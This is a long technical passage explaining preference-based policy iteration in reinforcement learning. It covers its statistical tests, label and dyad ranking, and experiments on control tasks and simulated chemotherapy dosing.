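Action a is preferred if its trajectory is more often the better of the two. This definition compares two actions under the current policy, whereas the 2012 definition depends on which policies are optimal overall. The comparison therefore suits policy iteration, where the aim of each round is to find which action would improve on the current policy. It also requires far less computation, because a program can estimate both probabilities by running the two actions and counting how often each one wins.

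If the five policies are again treated as actions, A and B tie, each winning half the time. D beats A in 60% of comparisons and loses the other 40%, although neither dominates the other. D would win however close the medium outcome was to the good one. When m is 0.9, A has an expected return of 0.9 and D has 0.6, so the win-probability rule picks the action with the lower expected return. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a preference can have more than one meaning. They note that if there is an underlying reward, a preference may simply mean that one action has the higher expected return.

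The two definitions can contradict each other, at least with the narrow family of increasing sets. The café example can be extended to have three middling outcomes, no two of them comparable. One action gives the best outcome a third of the time and the worst otherwise. Another gives each middling outcome with probability one third. The first action is more likely to give the best outcome and exactly as likely to reach any particular middling outcome or better, so it dominates under the narrow family. But it loses two comparisons out of three, so the 2011 rule favours the second action.

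Testing every increasing set removes the contradiction for discrete distributions. If P dominates P′ on all these sets, Russell's result lets us pair each outcome of P with an outcome of P′ that is no better. Two independent runs of P′ beat each other equally often, and replacing one run's outcome with its paired outcome from P can only help that side. If P is strictly better than P′, it therefore wins more often than it loses. Full dominance and the win-probability rule can differ only when dominance leaves two actions unordered and the win-probability rule picks one.

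The win-probability rule yields a preference between two actions unless the two probabilities are exactly equal. This can be a drawback because incomparable pairs count for neither side. If 96% of pairs are incomparable and the rest split 3% to 1%, the rule still yields a preference. Its preferences also aren't guaranteed to be transitive. Three actions can form a cycle in which each beats the next, so there may be no best action.

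### The framework and the algorithm

The program in the 2012 paper's cancer experiment follows the win-probability rule. For each pair of actions in a state, it generates 10 pairs of trajectories and counts how often each action leads to the better one. A sign test then checks whether one count is significantly higher, at a level of 0.1, by calculating how likely a fair coin would be to produce a result at least as uneven. If all 10 pairs are comparable and the test is one-sided, an action needs at least 8 wins.

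In practice, the test makes the program much less likely to record a preference. D's trajectory beats A's 60% of the time, but D would reach 8 wins in only about 17% of such tests, so the program would usually record no preference between them. More roll-outs would reveal the difference more reliably, but D still would not dominate A.

Testing dominance directly would be much harder. The program would have to compare the probabilities of every increasing set, and ten mutually incomparable trajectories alone have 1,024 such sets. In a detailed simulation, hardly any trajectory occurs twice, so the program could learn little about most of these probabilities from ten runs per action. Counting wins is a sensible substitute, but the dominance-based theory of optimal policies doesn't automatically apply to what the program learns.

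Fürnkranz and colleagues describe the framework as a generalisation of ordinary reinforcement learning that needs only a partial order among policies. This is true of the general idea but not of dominance, which leaves many policies unordered even when returns are numerical, as A and B show. Recovering the ordinary method requires comparing policies by expected return instead. The framework's main achievement is to give "optimal" a clear meaning when outcomes have no scores and some are incomparable, which an algorithm that only counts wins doesn't do.

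The researchers leave open how preferences among trajectories, states and actions depend on one another, including when local preferences between actions are enough to recover a globally optimal policy. They consider this less pressing for PBPI because roll-outs produce the trajectories it compares. Developing a method that learns without roll-outs would require answering this question, and one of their stated goals is a preference-based version of Q-learning, which learns action values from experience.

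Preferences lack a counterpart to the Bellman equation, which computes an action's value from the immediate reward and the value of the next state. The equation lets a learner use what it knows about one state to evaluate the states that lead to it. Preferences don't always carry over from one state to earlier ones. Suppose a doctor judges treatments by their peak toxicity, and two ways of continuing a treatment would reach peaks of 2 and 3. The first is better for a patient whose toxicity has stayed low. If the patient has already reached 4, the two complete treatments tie because both have a peak of 4.

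## How preference-based policy iteration works

Preference-based policy iteration (PBPI) compares roll-outs that start in the same sampled state but with different actions, so it doesn't need a Bellman equation. It then trains a label ranker on many of these comparisons, which gives it a policy for states it never sampled.

### The loop

The program starts with a random policy, a set of sample states, a limit on the number of rounds and a procedure for comparing two actions.

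```
policy ← random
repeat
    examples ← empty
    for each sample state s
        for each pair of actions a, b
            run roll-outs from s: take a, then follow policy
            run roll-outs from s: take b, then follow policy
            if a is significantly better, add (s, a over b)
            if b is significantly better, add (s, b over a)
    ranker ← label ranker trained on examples
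    policy ← take the ranker's top action in each state
until a stopping rule applies
```

The street vendor example from the first section shows why the program empties its list of examples every round. Suppose her first policy is to move every day, which earns nothing. Selling at the corner for one day and then following this policy returns 1, while moving returns 0, so selling is preferred. Selling is also preferred at the square, so the new policy is always to sell. If she follows that policy afterward, moving from the corner returns 18 and selling there returns 10, so the preference at the corner reverses. A third round changes nothing. The first-round preference at the corner was correct only if she moved every day afterward.

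The program can reuse an action's roll-outs in every comparison involving that action. With four actions and 10 roll-outs per action, it can make all six comparisons from 40 roll-outs, whereas using new ones for each pair would take 120. The older classification-based algorithm also needs 40. But reusing roll-outs makes the comparisons depend on one another, because an unlucky set counts against an action in all three of its comparisons.

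If the task has a clear measure of success, the program can test each new policy and stop when one succeeds or does worse than the last. Without such a measure, it can stop when two successive policies barely differ. Policies may also alternate without settling, so Cheng and colleagues set a limit of 10 rounds.

### Deciding a comparison

A handful of roll-outs can favour the worse action by luck, so the program stores a preference only if the difference passes a statistical test. When the simulator provides rewards, a t-test on the average returns will do. With K roll-outs per action and standard deviations s_a and s_b, the program calculates

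t = (mean return of a − mean return of b) / √((s_a² + s_b²) / K)

and stores the preference if t is large enough. With 10 roll-outs per action, standard deviations of 1.3 and a one-sided level of 0.05, the averages must differ by about 1. Raising the number of roll-outs to 200 lowers this threshold to about 0.21.

A t-test needs numerical returns, so it works only for tasks that already have rewards. The sign test from the cancer experiment needs only a count of wins. Its one-sided threshold is 8 wins out of 10 because the probability of at least 8 heads in 10 fair coin tosses is (45 + 10 + 1)/1,024, or about 0.055, which is below the level of 0.1, while the probability of at least 7 is about 0.172. A two-sided test also counts equally uneven results in the other direction, which doubles the probability for 8 wins to about 0.109. This is just above 0.1, so the two-sided test requires 9 wins.

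Because the program checks for a preference in either direction, it stores one between two equally good actions about 11% of the time if it requires 8 wins, and about 2% if it requires 9. These errors do little harm, since either action is a good choice. Storing the wrong preference between unequal actions matters more. If one action wins 60% of the time, as D did against A, and the program requires 8 wins, it stores the correct preference in about 17% of states and the wrong one in only about 1%, so roughly 93% of the stored preferences are correct.

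If the program stored whichever action won more often, it would get a preference in about 80% of states rather than 18%, and about 79% of those preferences would be correct. A learner that averages over many similar states could learn more from this larger, noisier set, so a strict test isn't necessarily best.

If the program drops incomparable pairs, it has fewer than 10 to test, and the requirements change:

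| Comparable pairs | Wins needed, one-sided | Wins needed, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 9 |
| 9 | 7 | 8 |
| 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | Impossible |
| 3 or fewer | Impossible | Impossible |

Under the one-sided test, 4 wins and 6 incomparable pairs are enough for a preference, but 7 wins and 3 losses are not. A preference can therefore depend on a small and unusual share of the runs. For example, a high dose and a low dose might trade tumour size against toxicity whenever both patients survive. Those pairs are incomparable, and so are pairs in which both patients die, so only pairs with exactly one death count. The stored preference then depends entirely on the risk of death. Many doctors might accept that, but nobody chose to ignore tumour size and toxicity.

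The sign test follows the win-probability rule, so it can favour the action with the lower expected return, whereas a t-test with enough roll-outs would favour the action with the higher one. Even when the tests agree, the sign test tends to need more data. For small differences between normally distributed returns, it needs about 57% more roll-outs than the t-test to detect the better action equally reliably.

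### States without a clear winner

Suppose the roll-outs in a state give four actions average returns of 8.0, 7.8, 5.0 and 4.9, and differences below 1 are not significant. The six comparisons come out as follows:

| Actions | Difference | Stored preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.2 | None |
| 1 and 3 | 3.0 | 1 over 3 |
| 1 and 4 | 3.1 | 1 over 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 2.8 | 2 over 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 2.9 | 2 over 4 |
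| 3 and 4 | 0.1 | None |

The classification-based variant that stores only clear winners discards this state because action 1 is not significantly better than action 2, even though 40 roll-outs have shown that actions 3 and 4 are poor choices. PBPI keeps four of the six preferences from the same roll-outs. The two missing preferences are between actions that differ by 0.2 and 0.1, so guessing them wrong would do little harm.

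Some of this waste is specific to that variant. Lagoudakis and Parr's original algorithm could have stored actions 3 and 4 as negative examples. But a negative example records only that an action is bad, not which of two bad actions is worse. If action 4 had averaged 3.0, PBPI would also have stored a preference for action 3 over action 4. That could help in a nearby state where actions 1 and 2 do badly and the choice is between 3 and 4.

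As the number of actions grows, it becomes rarer for one action to be clearly best. If a designer divides the same range of pushing forces into 17 steps instead of 3, the best force has close neighbours that do almost as well. Forces at opposite ends of the range are still easy to tell apart, so PBPI can still collect preferences.

PBPI can also learn from a state after trying only two actions, whereas the classifier needs results for all of them. This lets the program visit more states with the same number of roll-outs, but it gets fewer preferences. With five actions, ten batches of roll-outs can cover all the actions in two states, giving up to 20 preferences, or two actions in each of five states, giving up to 5. Some of the 20 preferences are redundant, because four comparisons between neighbouring actions in the ranking are enough to order all five.

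### From pairs to a ranking

The stored preferences cover only the sample states, and often only some of the action pairs in those states. To get a complete policy, PBPI uses label ranking, a type of supervised learning that orders all the labels for any given input. Here the inputs are states and the labels are actions. Using an ordinary classifier with a separate class for each possible order would be impractical, because 17 actions have about 356 trillion orders.

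In *Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences*, Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues break the problem into yes-or-no questions. Their method, which the PBPI researchers call learning by pairwise comparison, trains a separate model for every pair of labels (here, actions). With k actions this takes k(k − 1)/2 models, or 3 models for 3 actions and 136 for 17. The model for actions 1 and 2 learns only from states that have a stored preference between those two actions. The preferences can be incomplete and can contradict one another.

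A toy dataset in the paper has seven examples, each with three yes-or-no attributes. Together they contain 11 of the 21 possible preferences among the labels a, b and c. The model for a and b gets four training examples, the model for b and c gets three, and the model for a and c gets four. They might learn these rules:

- a beats b if the second attribute is present.
- b beats c if the third attribute is present.
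- a beats c if the first or third attribute is present.

For a new input with only the third attribute, b beats a and c, and a beats c, so the order is b, a, c. The paper's diagram shows a, b, c, which doesn't match the rule for a and b.

Any two-class learning method can supply the models. Cheng and colleagues used small neural networks for their control tasks and logistic regression for cancer treatment. Each model outputs a number between 0 and 1. If f₁₂ is the output in favour of action 1 over action 2, then f₂₁ = 1 − f₁₂ is the output in favour of action 2. Weighted voting adds up the outputs in favour of each action. With f₁₂ = 0.6, f₁₃ = 0.9 and f₂₃ = 0.7, the totals are:

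| | Against 1 | Against 2 | Against 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | – | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Action 2 | 0.4 | – | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Action 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | – | 0.4 |

The ranking is 1, 2, 3, so the policy takes action 1. The output of 0.9 measures confidence that action 1 is better than action 3 in this state, not how much better it is or what share of the runs it wins. If one action beat another in 60% of the runs in every state, enough roll-outs would produce the same preference everywhere, and the model's output would approach 1.

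If each output is the correct probability that one action ranks above the other, an action's expected rank is k minus its vote total, which gives 1.5, 1.9 and 2.6 in the example. This is because an action's rank is one plus the number of actions above it, and the expected number above action i is the sum of the probabilities 1 − fᵢⱼ over its k − 1 rivals. Sorting by votes is therefore the same as sorting by expected rank. Hüllermeier and colleagues show that this maximises the expected Spearman rank correlation, a measure of agreement between two rankings based on the squared differences in position.

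PBPI uses only the top-ranked action, however, and the action with the best expected rank isn't always the one most likely to be best. Suppose the correct order is 1, 2, 3 with probability 0.50, 1, 3, 2 with probability 0.05, and 2, 3, 1 with probability 0.45. Action 1 is best with probability 0.55, and it beats each of the other actions with the same probability. But the vote totals are 1.1 for action 1, 1.4 for action 2 and 0.5 for action 3, so PBPI chooses action 2. Weighted voting effectively penalises action 1 for its 45% chance of coming last, which may be sensible caution.

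The models' predictions can also be inconsistent, because the program trains each model separately. For example, they may rank action 1 above action 2, action 2 above action 3, and action 3 above action 1. Voting still gives an order unless the totals tie, but any order must conflict with at least one model's prediction.

Other label rankers avoid such cycles by learning one scoring function per action and sorting the scores. They need only k functions, but Hüllermeier and colleagues found that pairwise comparison took less computation to train and was at least competitive in accuracy. Each stored preference trains only one model, so the total training effort depends on the number of preferences, not the number of models. PBPI can use any label ranker that accepts pairwise preferences.

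### Between action values and a single best action

Cheng and colleagues describe a ranking of actions as a compromise between learning a value for every action, as Q-learning does, and learning only which action is best. In their view, knowing only the best action gives the program too little information to explore alternatives.

| What the program learns | Identifies the best action | Identifies the next best | Shows how much worse it is |
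|---|---|---|---|
| A value for every action | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A ranking of the actions | Yes | Yes | No |
| The best action only | Yes | No | No |

A ranking is useful when the best action is unavailable, or for exploring without choosing at random. But it doesn't show how much worse the alternative is. Action values of 8.0, 7.8, 5.0 and 4.9 give the same ranking as 8.0, 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8, so a program that explores by rank would treat two states with these values alike. Trying the second action once lowers the expected return by 0.2 in the first state and by 7 in the second.

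### What the method requires

The biggest requirement is still the resettable simulator, which the program has to run many times. With 100 sample states, four actions, 10 roll-outs per action and 1,000 steps per roll-out, one round takes 4 million simulated steps.

Having people compare the trajectories instead of a program would be even harder. The same 100 states have 600 pairs of actions, so 10 paired runs for each pair would require 6,000 comparisons per round. At 10 seconds each, these would take nearly 17 hours, and the next round would need new comparisons because the policy has changed. In their experiments, Cheng and colleagues had a program compare the trajectories, using numerical returns in the control tasks and a fixed rule in the cancer task. PBPI therefore does not need a numerical reward, but in practice someone still has to write a rule that compares trajectories automatically.

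The number of models grows roughly with the square of the number of actions, k. A hundred actions need 4,950 models and a thousand need 499,500. A program can find the top action by consulting only about k · log(k) of the models, but it still has to store them all.

Label ranking also requires a fixed, finite list of actions. If the choice is a continuous quantity, such as a dose or a steering angle, the designer has to divide it into steps. The label ranker then treats the steps as unrelated names. It doesn't use the fact that a dose of 0.7 lies between 0.4 and 1.0, so what it learns about one dose doesn't carry over to its neighbours. Adding a fifth dose to a list of four requires four new models, which have no training data at first.

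### Describing actions by features

*Dyad Ranking with Generalized Plackett-Luce Models* (Schäfer, 2018) replaces the label ranker in PBPI with a method that describes actions by their properties, and leaves the rest of the loop much the same. A dyad is a pair of feature lists, here one for the state and one for the action. The program learns a single function that scores any such pair, and ranks the actions in a state by their scores.

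In the simplest version, the state has r features in a list x, the action has c features in a list y, and the program learns a table W of r × c weights. Each weight multiplies one state feature by one action feature, and the score is the sum of all these products, xᵀWy. The Plackett–Luce model turns the scores into probabilities of rankings. It fills the first place by choosing an action a with probability

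exp(xᵀWy_a) / Σ_b exp(xᵀWy_b)

where y_a is the feature list of action a and the sum runs over all available actions. It fills the second place in the same way from the remaining actions, and so on. With only two actions, this is the Bradley–Terry model, with the score as the hidden value. Training adjusts W to make the observed rankings as probable as possible. The scores can't form a cycle, because they are ordinary numbers.

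Take a pole that has to stay upright on a cart. Let the state features be the pole's lean and a constant 1, and let the action features be the force F, as a fraction of full strength, and its square. Suppose the program has learned the score 20 · lean · F − 2F². When the lean is 0.1, the score is 2F − 2F², which gives:

| Force | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −4 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
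| Probability of first place | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

The program ranks a half-strength push first. It can also rank an untried force without new training. For example, a force of 0.75 scores 0.375 and comes second. The table W has four weights here, however many forces are on the list. With 17 forces, a separate linear score for each would need 34 weights, and pairwise comparison with logistic regression would need 272.

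This efficiency depends on choosing suitable features. If force were the only action feature, the score in any state would be a multiple of the force, so the top action would always be a full push in one direction or the other, unless the multiplier were zero. This may be fine for some control tasks, but in medicine it would mean always prescribing the highest or lowest dose. Schäfer warns that learning cannot succeed if the features are uninformative or if multiplying them in pairs misrepresents how they interact. If the only feature of each action is its identity, the model reduces to a separate linear score for each action and cannot generalize to untried ones. Schäfer also proposes a neural network version that learns how to combine the features.

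The program can also use the probabilities to explore, by choosing each action with its probability of first place instead of always taking the top action. Multiplying all the scores by a constant before computing the probabilities controls how much it explores. With a constant of 5, the program in the example would choose the half-strength push about 86% of the time instead of 42%. Schäfer also suggests sampling more states where the predicted ranking is uncertain, and skipping some roll-outs where it is more certain.

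Dyad ranking replaces the quadratic number of models with one and makes it easier to add actions. The program still ranks a finite list of candidates, so choosing freely from a continuous range would require searching for the force or dose with the highest score. The program also still needs a resettable simulator to produce the rankings it learns from.

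## What the experiments showed

Cheng and colleagues tested PBPI on two control tasks and simulated chemotherapy. The control tasks have numerical rewards, so they could compare PBPI with the older classification-based method. For chemotherapy, they replaced the reward with a rule that compares whole trajectories.

### Two control tasks

The control tasks are the inverted pendulum and the mountain car. In the pendulum task, a state consists of the pole's angle and angular velocity. The program receives a reward of 1 for every step in which the pole is above the horizontal, and a policy succeeds if it keeps the pole up for more than 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. In the mountain car task, a state consists of the car's position and velocity. The program receives a reward of -1 per step until the car leaves the valley, and a policy succeeds if it gets the car out in fewer than 75 steps.

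Each task normally has three actions: full force one way, full force the other way, or no force. The researchers also divided the same range of forces into 5, 9 and 17 steps, so that one action would less often be clearly best. They added random noise to every force, so the same action could have different results.

Three learners took part. All of them ran the same kind of roll-outs and applied a t-test to the returns, but they kept different information:

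| Learner | What it stores from a state | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The best action, if it significantly beats all the others | A classifier |
| Best-action ranker | The best action's win over each other action, under the same condition | A label ranker |
| PBPI | Every significant preference between two actions | A label ranker |

Comparing PBPI with the best-action ranker helps explain any advantage PBPI might have. The ranker gets the same information as the classifier but uses the same type of model as PBPI. If label ranking alone improved the policies, its policies would improve too.

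Performance also depends on the settings. The researchers tried five values each for the number of sample states and the limit on roll-outs per action, both ranging from 10 to 200, and three significance levels. They ran each of the 75 combinations ten times, which gives 750 runs per learner for each task and number of actions. The number of roll-outs per round ranges from 300, with 10 states, a limit of 10 and three actions, to as many as 680,000, with 200 states, a limit of 200 and 17 actions.

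The researchers sorted the successful runs by the total number of steps in their roll-outs and plotted a cumulative success rate. If a curve reaches 0.4 at one million steps, 40% of the 750 runs produced a successful policy using at most a million steps. Each curve therefore combines runs with many different settings and doesn't show a single program improving with experience. Its final height is the success rate over all 750 runs, including those with only 10 sample states. Tuning the settings first could give better results than the curves suggest, and might narrow the gap between the learners.

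As the number of actions grew, PBPI succeeded clearly more often than the classifier and the best-action ranker, whose final success rates fell while PBPI's stayed about the same. PBPI also usually needed fewer simulated steps to reach a given success rate. The best-action ranker also uses label ranking, so PBPI's advantage seems to come mainly from the extra preferences and not from label ranking itself.

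### How much each learner could use

Fürnkranz and colleagues measured how much of the roll-out data each learner could use. The table shows the average share of sample states that gave at least one training example, and the share of all possible pairwise preferences that the learner obtained. The classifier stores only the winning action, so its share counts the preferences implied by that win.

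| Task | Actions | States: classifier and best-action ranker | States: PBPI | Preferences: classifier and best-action ranker | Preferences: PBPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 3 | 0.589 | 0.736 | 0.393 | 0.631 |
| Pendulum | 5 | 0.400 | 0.759 | 0.160 | 0.581 |
| Pendulum | 9 | 0.273 | 0.776 | 0.061 | 0.543 |
| Mountain car | 3 | 0.316 | 0.453 | 0.211 | 0.349 |
| Mountain car | 5 | 0.231 | 0.510 | 0.093 | 0.311 |
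| Mountain car | 9 | 0.149 | 0.539 | 0.033 | 0.281 |

With nine actions on the pendulum, the classifier had to discard almost three quarters of the states, while PBPI could still use more than three quarters. PBPI's share of usable states doesn't fall with more actions, because the larger sets contain the smaller ones. If full force left is clearly better than full force right, it still is after the designer adds intermediate forces. But PBPI's share of possible preferences falls slowly, because neighbouring forces are hard to tell apart.

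Nine actions form 36 pairs, so PBPI obtained about 19.5 preferences per sample state on the pendulum, compared with 2.2 for the best-action ranker. With three actions, the numbers were 1.9 and 1.2.

Results varied widely around these averages. For the mountain car with nine actions, PBPI's average share of usable states was 0.539, with a standard deviation of 0.273. The comparison also left out Lagoudakis and Parr's negative examples, and including them might have narrowed the gap.

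Numerical returns decided every preference in this study, so the results show that PBPI makes better use of roll-outs, but not that it can learn from human judgments. Fürnkranz and colleagues also tried the sign test in preliminary experiments and reported essentially the same pattern, though the test was more conservative.

### Comparing only two actions per state

The researchers also tested whether PBPI should try fewer actions in each state and visit more states. They compared the full method with three versions that pick two actions at random in each state. For five actions, and taking 100 sample states as the starting point, the versions differ as follows:

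| Version | Sample states | Batches of roll-outs | Possible preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PBPI | 100 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Two actions, same number of states | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Two actions, same number of roll-outs | 250 | 500 | 250 |
| Two actions, same number of preferences | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

On the pendulum with five actions, all three versions needed more simulated steps than full PBPI to reach the same success rate. The other tasks gave similar results.

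When the researchers plotted success against the number of stored preferences instead, they found no clear differences. The last version drew its preferences from ten times as many states as full PBPI, but their curves almost coincided. In this task, ten preferences from one state were about as useful as one preference from each of ten states. Trying only two actions would make more sense if judgments were hard to obtain and simulations were easy to run, but the study did not test this with human judges.

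### Simulated chemotherapy

The chemotherapy experiment uses the model from Zhao and colleagues without their scores. Each month the program sees a patient's tumour size Y and toxicity X, and chooses a dose D of 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 or 1.0. The researchers left out a dose of 0 because doctors commonly continue some treatment to prevent a relapse. The state then changes by

ΔY = 0.15 · max(X, X₀) − 1.2(D − 0.5)

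ΔX = 0.1 · max(Y, Y₀) + 1.2(D − 0.5)

where X₀ and Y₀ are the patient's starting values. Toxicity makes the tumour grow faster, and the tumour raises toxicity. Once the tumour reaches 0, it stays there. The model describes chemotherapy in general and doesn't represent any particular cancer.

Suppose a patient starts with a tumour size of 1.5 and a toxicity of 0.5. After one month, the four doses give these results:

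| Dose | Tumour | Toxicity | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.055 | 0.17 | 2.225 |
| 0.4 | 1.695 | 0.53 | 2.225 |
| 0.7 | 1.335 | 0.89 | 2.225 |
| 1.0 | 0.975 | 1.25 | 2.225 |

Each increase in dose leaves a smaller tumour but more toxicity, so no result is better on both criteria. Because the two changes are equal in size, tumour size and toxicity add up to the same number in every row. The model sets the patient's death rate at exp(−4 + Y + X), which depends only on that sum. All four doses therefore carry the same risk of death in the first month, about 14%.

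The dose affects later survival because toxicity and tumour size each increase the other's growth, at different rates. Once the tumour has disappeared, a low dose reduces toxicity without letting the tumour grow back. A good policy should therefore adjust the dose to the patient's condition, for example by lowering it after a cure, rather than keep it constant.

The program compares two complete treatments by a fixed rule:

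- If only one patient survives, that treatment is better.
- If both patients die, the treatments are incomparable.
- If both survive, one treatment is at least as good as the other if its peak toxicity and its final tumour size are both no higher. If each treatment is better on one of these criteria, they are incomparable.

The first part gives survival absolute priority over the other two criteria, and the last part is a Pareto rule. The program applied these rules to the 10 pairs of treatments used in each sign test. It trained on 1,000 simulated patients, with starting tumour size and toxicity drawn at random between 0 and 2. The researchers then tested the learned policy on 200 new patients, comparing it with the four constant doses and a policy that picked a random dose every month.

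### What the learned policy beat

The researchers plotted each policy's average final tumour size against its average peak toxicity. The learned policy's toxicity was between that of random dosing and that of the constant dose of 0.4. None of the six policies was worse than another on both averages, which is a weak result because it holds even for random dosing.

A stricter test uses the convex hull of the constant policies, which contains every pair of averages that a hospital could get by randomly assigning patients to constant doses. Suppose one dose gives an average tumour size of 5 and a toxicity of 1, and another gives 1 and 5. Tossing a coin for each patient would give averages of 3 and 3. Neither constant dose beats a policy with averages of 3.2 and 3.2 on both criteria, but the coin toss does. A policy with averages of 2.8 and 2.8 beats the coin toss on both.

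The learned policy lay outside the hull, on the favourable side, so no lottery over constant doses could beat it on both averages. This is evidence that it had learned to adjust the dose to the patient. Random dosing lay inside the hull, so some lottery over constant doses would do better than it.

However, this result doesn't show that the policy was close to optimal. Constant doses ignore the patient's condition, so a simple hand-written rule for adjusting the dose might also fall outside the hull. The averages also don't show how individual patients fared, and the graph leaves out deaths.

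Fürnkranz and colleagues also tested survival separately by calculating each test patient's probability of surviving under each policy, ranking the policies for every patient, and averaging the ranks. The learned policy had the best average rank, and its lead over the others was statistically significant at the 0.05 level. But ranks don't show the size of an improvement. A policy that cuts every patient's risk of death from 50% to 49.9% gets the same top rank as one that cuts it to 10%.

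Neither version of the experiment included a learner trained on a numerical reward. The researchers point out that the classification-based method can't handle incomparable treatments, but this didn't rule out a comparison with Zhao and colleagues' approach, because tumour size, toxicity and survival can be measured for any policy, whatever feedback it learned from. The experiment therefore shows that PBPI can learn a useful policy without a numerical reward, but not that this policy is better than one learned with a numerical reward.

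### A later comparison with numerical rewards

In 2014, researchers developing another preference-based method ran PBPI on the same simulation alongside learners that used numerical rewards, including SARSA(λ), a standard algorithm that learns action values. The reward included Zhao and colleagues' score of −60 for death. The researchers trained each learner on up to 10,000 simulated treatments, tested its policy on 300 patients, and repeated the process 100 times.

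SARSA(λ) learned fastest, and PBPI earned less reward than the other learners. But when the learners had trained on fewer than 4,000 treatments, the two preference-based methods had higher survival rates than the reward-based methods.

The same researchers noticed that the simulation gives a preference learner few usable comparisons. If a share p of patients die under each of two doses, at least p² of the pairs are incomparable because both patients die. In the original model, the patient from the worked example has about an 87% chance of dying within six months on a constant dose of 0.4. With that death rate for both actions, at least 76% of pairs would be incomparable. The one-sided sign test needs at least four comparable pairs out of ten, and only about one test in five would have that many.

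They therefore changed the death rate to exp(−8 + 1.5(Y + X)), which lowers this patient's risk to about one in six. In the new version, PBPI and the other preference-based method had higher survival rates than all the alternatives but earned only about as much reward as constant or random dosing. The researchers took this as a sign that the reward doesn't express the real goal of treatment.

Each kind of learner may simply have done well on the goal it was given. The comparison rule puts survival above everything else, while the numerical reward allows a smaller tumour or lower toxicity to make up for some risk of death. A numerical learner with a much larger penalty for death might have matched PBPI on survival, but the experiment didn't include one. The result supports the concern that an arbitrary score can lead to a policy that people wouldn't choose, but it doesn't separate the effect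 of using comparisons from the effect of changing the goal.

Xu, Kamra and Liu later applied preference-based learning to simulated cancer and sepsis treatment. Their method learns a reward function from treatment goals, without expert demonstrations or human involvement while it learns the policy. Their work is related to PBPI but doesn't replicate it, since PBPI doesn't learn a reward function.

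### Describing the actions by features

Schäfer's experiments with dyad ranking also used the pendulum and the mountain car, with 17 actions in each. They compared PBPI's usual label ranker with a dyad ranker that uses the numerical values of the forces. The programs sampled 100 states for the pendulum and 50 for the mountain car. A pendulum policy had to keep the pole up for 700 steps.

Which method did better depended on the amount of feedback. When the programs tried all 17 actions in every sample state, the two methods performed almost equally well, with a slight advantage for the label ranker. When they tried only two or three random actions per state, the dyad ranker did better on both tasks. With two actions, each state can provide only one preference, so even 100 states would leave at least 36 of the label ranker's 136 models without data in that round. The dyad ranker avoids this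 problem because it uses a single function.

Schäfer also changed the mountain car's available forces after training. In one case, he weakened or removed some to imitate a failing motor, and in another he added stronger ones. The same learned policy got the car out of the valley with the original forces and both altered sets. The published trajectories all begin from one starting state, so they show that transfer to new actions is possible but not how reliable it is. On the pendulum, skipping some roll-outs when confidence in the ranking was high appeared to reduce the number of simulated steps.

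Schäfer also applied the method to repairing images. The program chose a sequence of operations, such as changing the brightness or sharpening the image, and could choose to stop. At each step it tried every available operation, let its current policy complete the sequence, and ranked the finished images. It then continued from the best one.

The training and test sets each came from 100 small pictures of clothing, which Schäfer distorted with a known sequence of four changes. The average error fell over successive rounds of training. But the comparisons in this task were also based on a numerical score, because a program ranked the images by their similarity to the undistorted original. Schäfer used the program to imitate human judgments, which would be needed for a damaged photograph that has no original.

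## From comparing whole trajectories to ranking actions

A person who compares two complete runs gives a single verdict on a long series of choices. Suppose a robot acts differently in 30 situations that occur in both runs. The verdict identifies the better run, but improving the policy requires knowing which action was better in each situation. Researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem. Wirth and Fürnkranz (2013) point out in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: A preliminary survey* that a preference between two complete trajectories need not hold between parts of them, because nobody knows how the missing parts influenced the verdict.

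PBPI avoids the problem by comparing roll-outs that start from the same state and differ only in their first action and random variation. This requires a resettable simulator and many comparisons. Wirth (2017), in *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that PBPI needs 300 comparisons per round even with 10 sample states, three actions and 10 roll-outs per action.

### Sharing the credit equally

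Wirth and Fürnkranz also published two methods that learn from the later states of a run as well as the first. *A Policy Iteration Algorithm for Learning from Preference-based Feedback* (2013) divides the credit equally among the states, while *EPMC* (2013), short for Every Visit Preference Monte Carlo, varies it from state to state.

Both methods make several runs from the same start state and compare every pair of runs. They then look for states that both runs visited but in which the program took different actions. To produce such states, the program follows its current policy until it reaches a state that it has already visited in that round. There it picks an action at random, favouring promising actions but never excluding the others. The methods don't have to reset the environment to arbitrary states, but they require a finite set of states, because two runs through a continuous space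 would hardly ever reach the same state.

The equal-credit method assumes that a preference depends only on the K states that the two runs share. A shared state is decisive if the winning run took the better action there. Before the comparison, each shared state has probability 1/2 of being decisive. The method also assumes that a run with the better action in p of the K states wins with probability p/K.

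Bayes' theorem then gives the probability that a particular state is decisive. Winning multiplies the probability of each value of p by 2p/K, and for a given p, each state is decisive with probability p/K. The answer is therefore 2/K² times the average of p² before the comparison. That average is K(K + 1)/4, so

P(the winner's action was better) = (K + 1) / (2K)

The probability is 1 with one shared state, 0.75 with two, 0.55 with ten and 0.505 with a hundred. A comparison between long runs that share many states therefore provides almost no information about any single action.

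Equal credit can also go to the wrong action. Suppose a courier makes the same trip twice, each time choosing a road and a car park. On the first trip she takes the motorway, which saves 20 minutes, and a slow car park, which adds 5 minutes. On the second she takes the slower road and the faster car park. She prefers the first trip because it was 15 minutes shorter. The method rightly favours the motorway, giving it a probability of 0.75 of being the better road, but it wrongly favours the slow car park with the same probability.

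More trips can correct the error. If she makes both decisions at random, half of the pairs of trips that differ in car park use the same road, and the trip with the faster car park always wins. In the other half, it wins half the time. The average credit for the faster car park is then 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625, which is enough to identify it. But if she always combined the motorway with the slow car park, more trips would not separate the effects of the two decisions. Exploration therefore has to vary the combinations of actions as well as the individual actions.

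### Using the lengths of the runs

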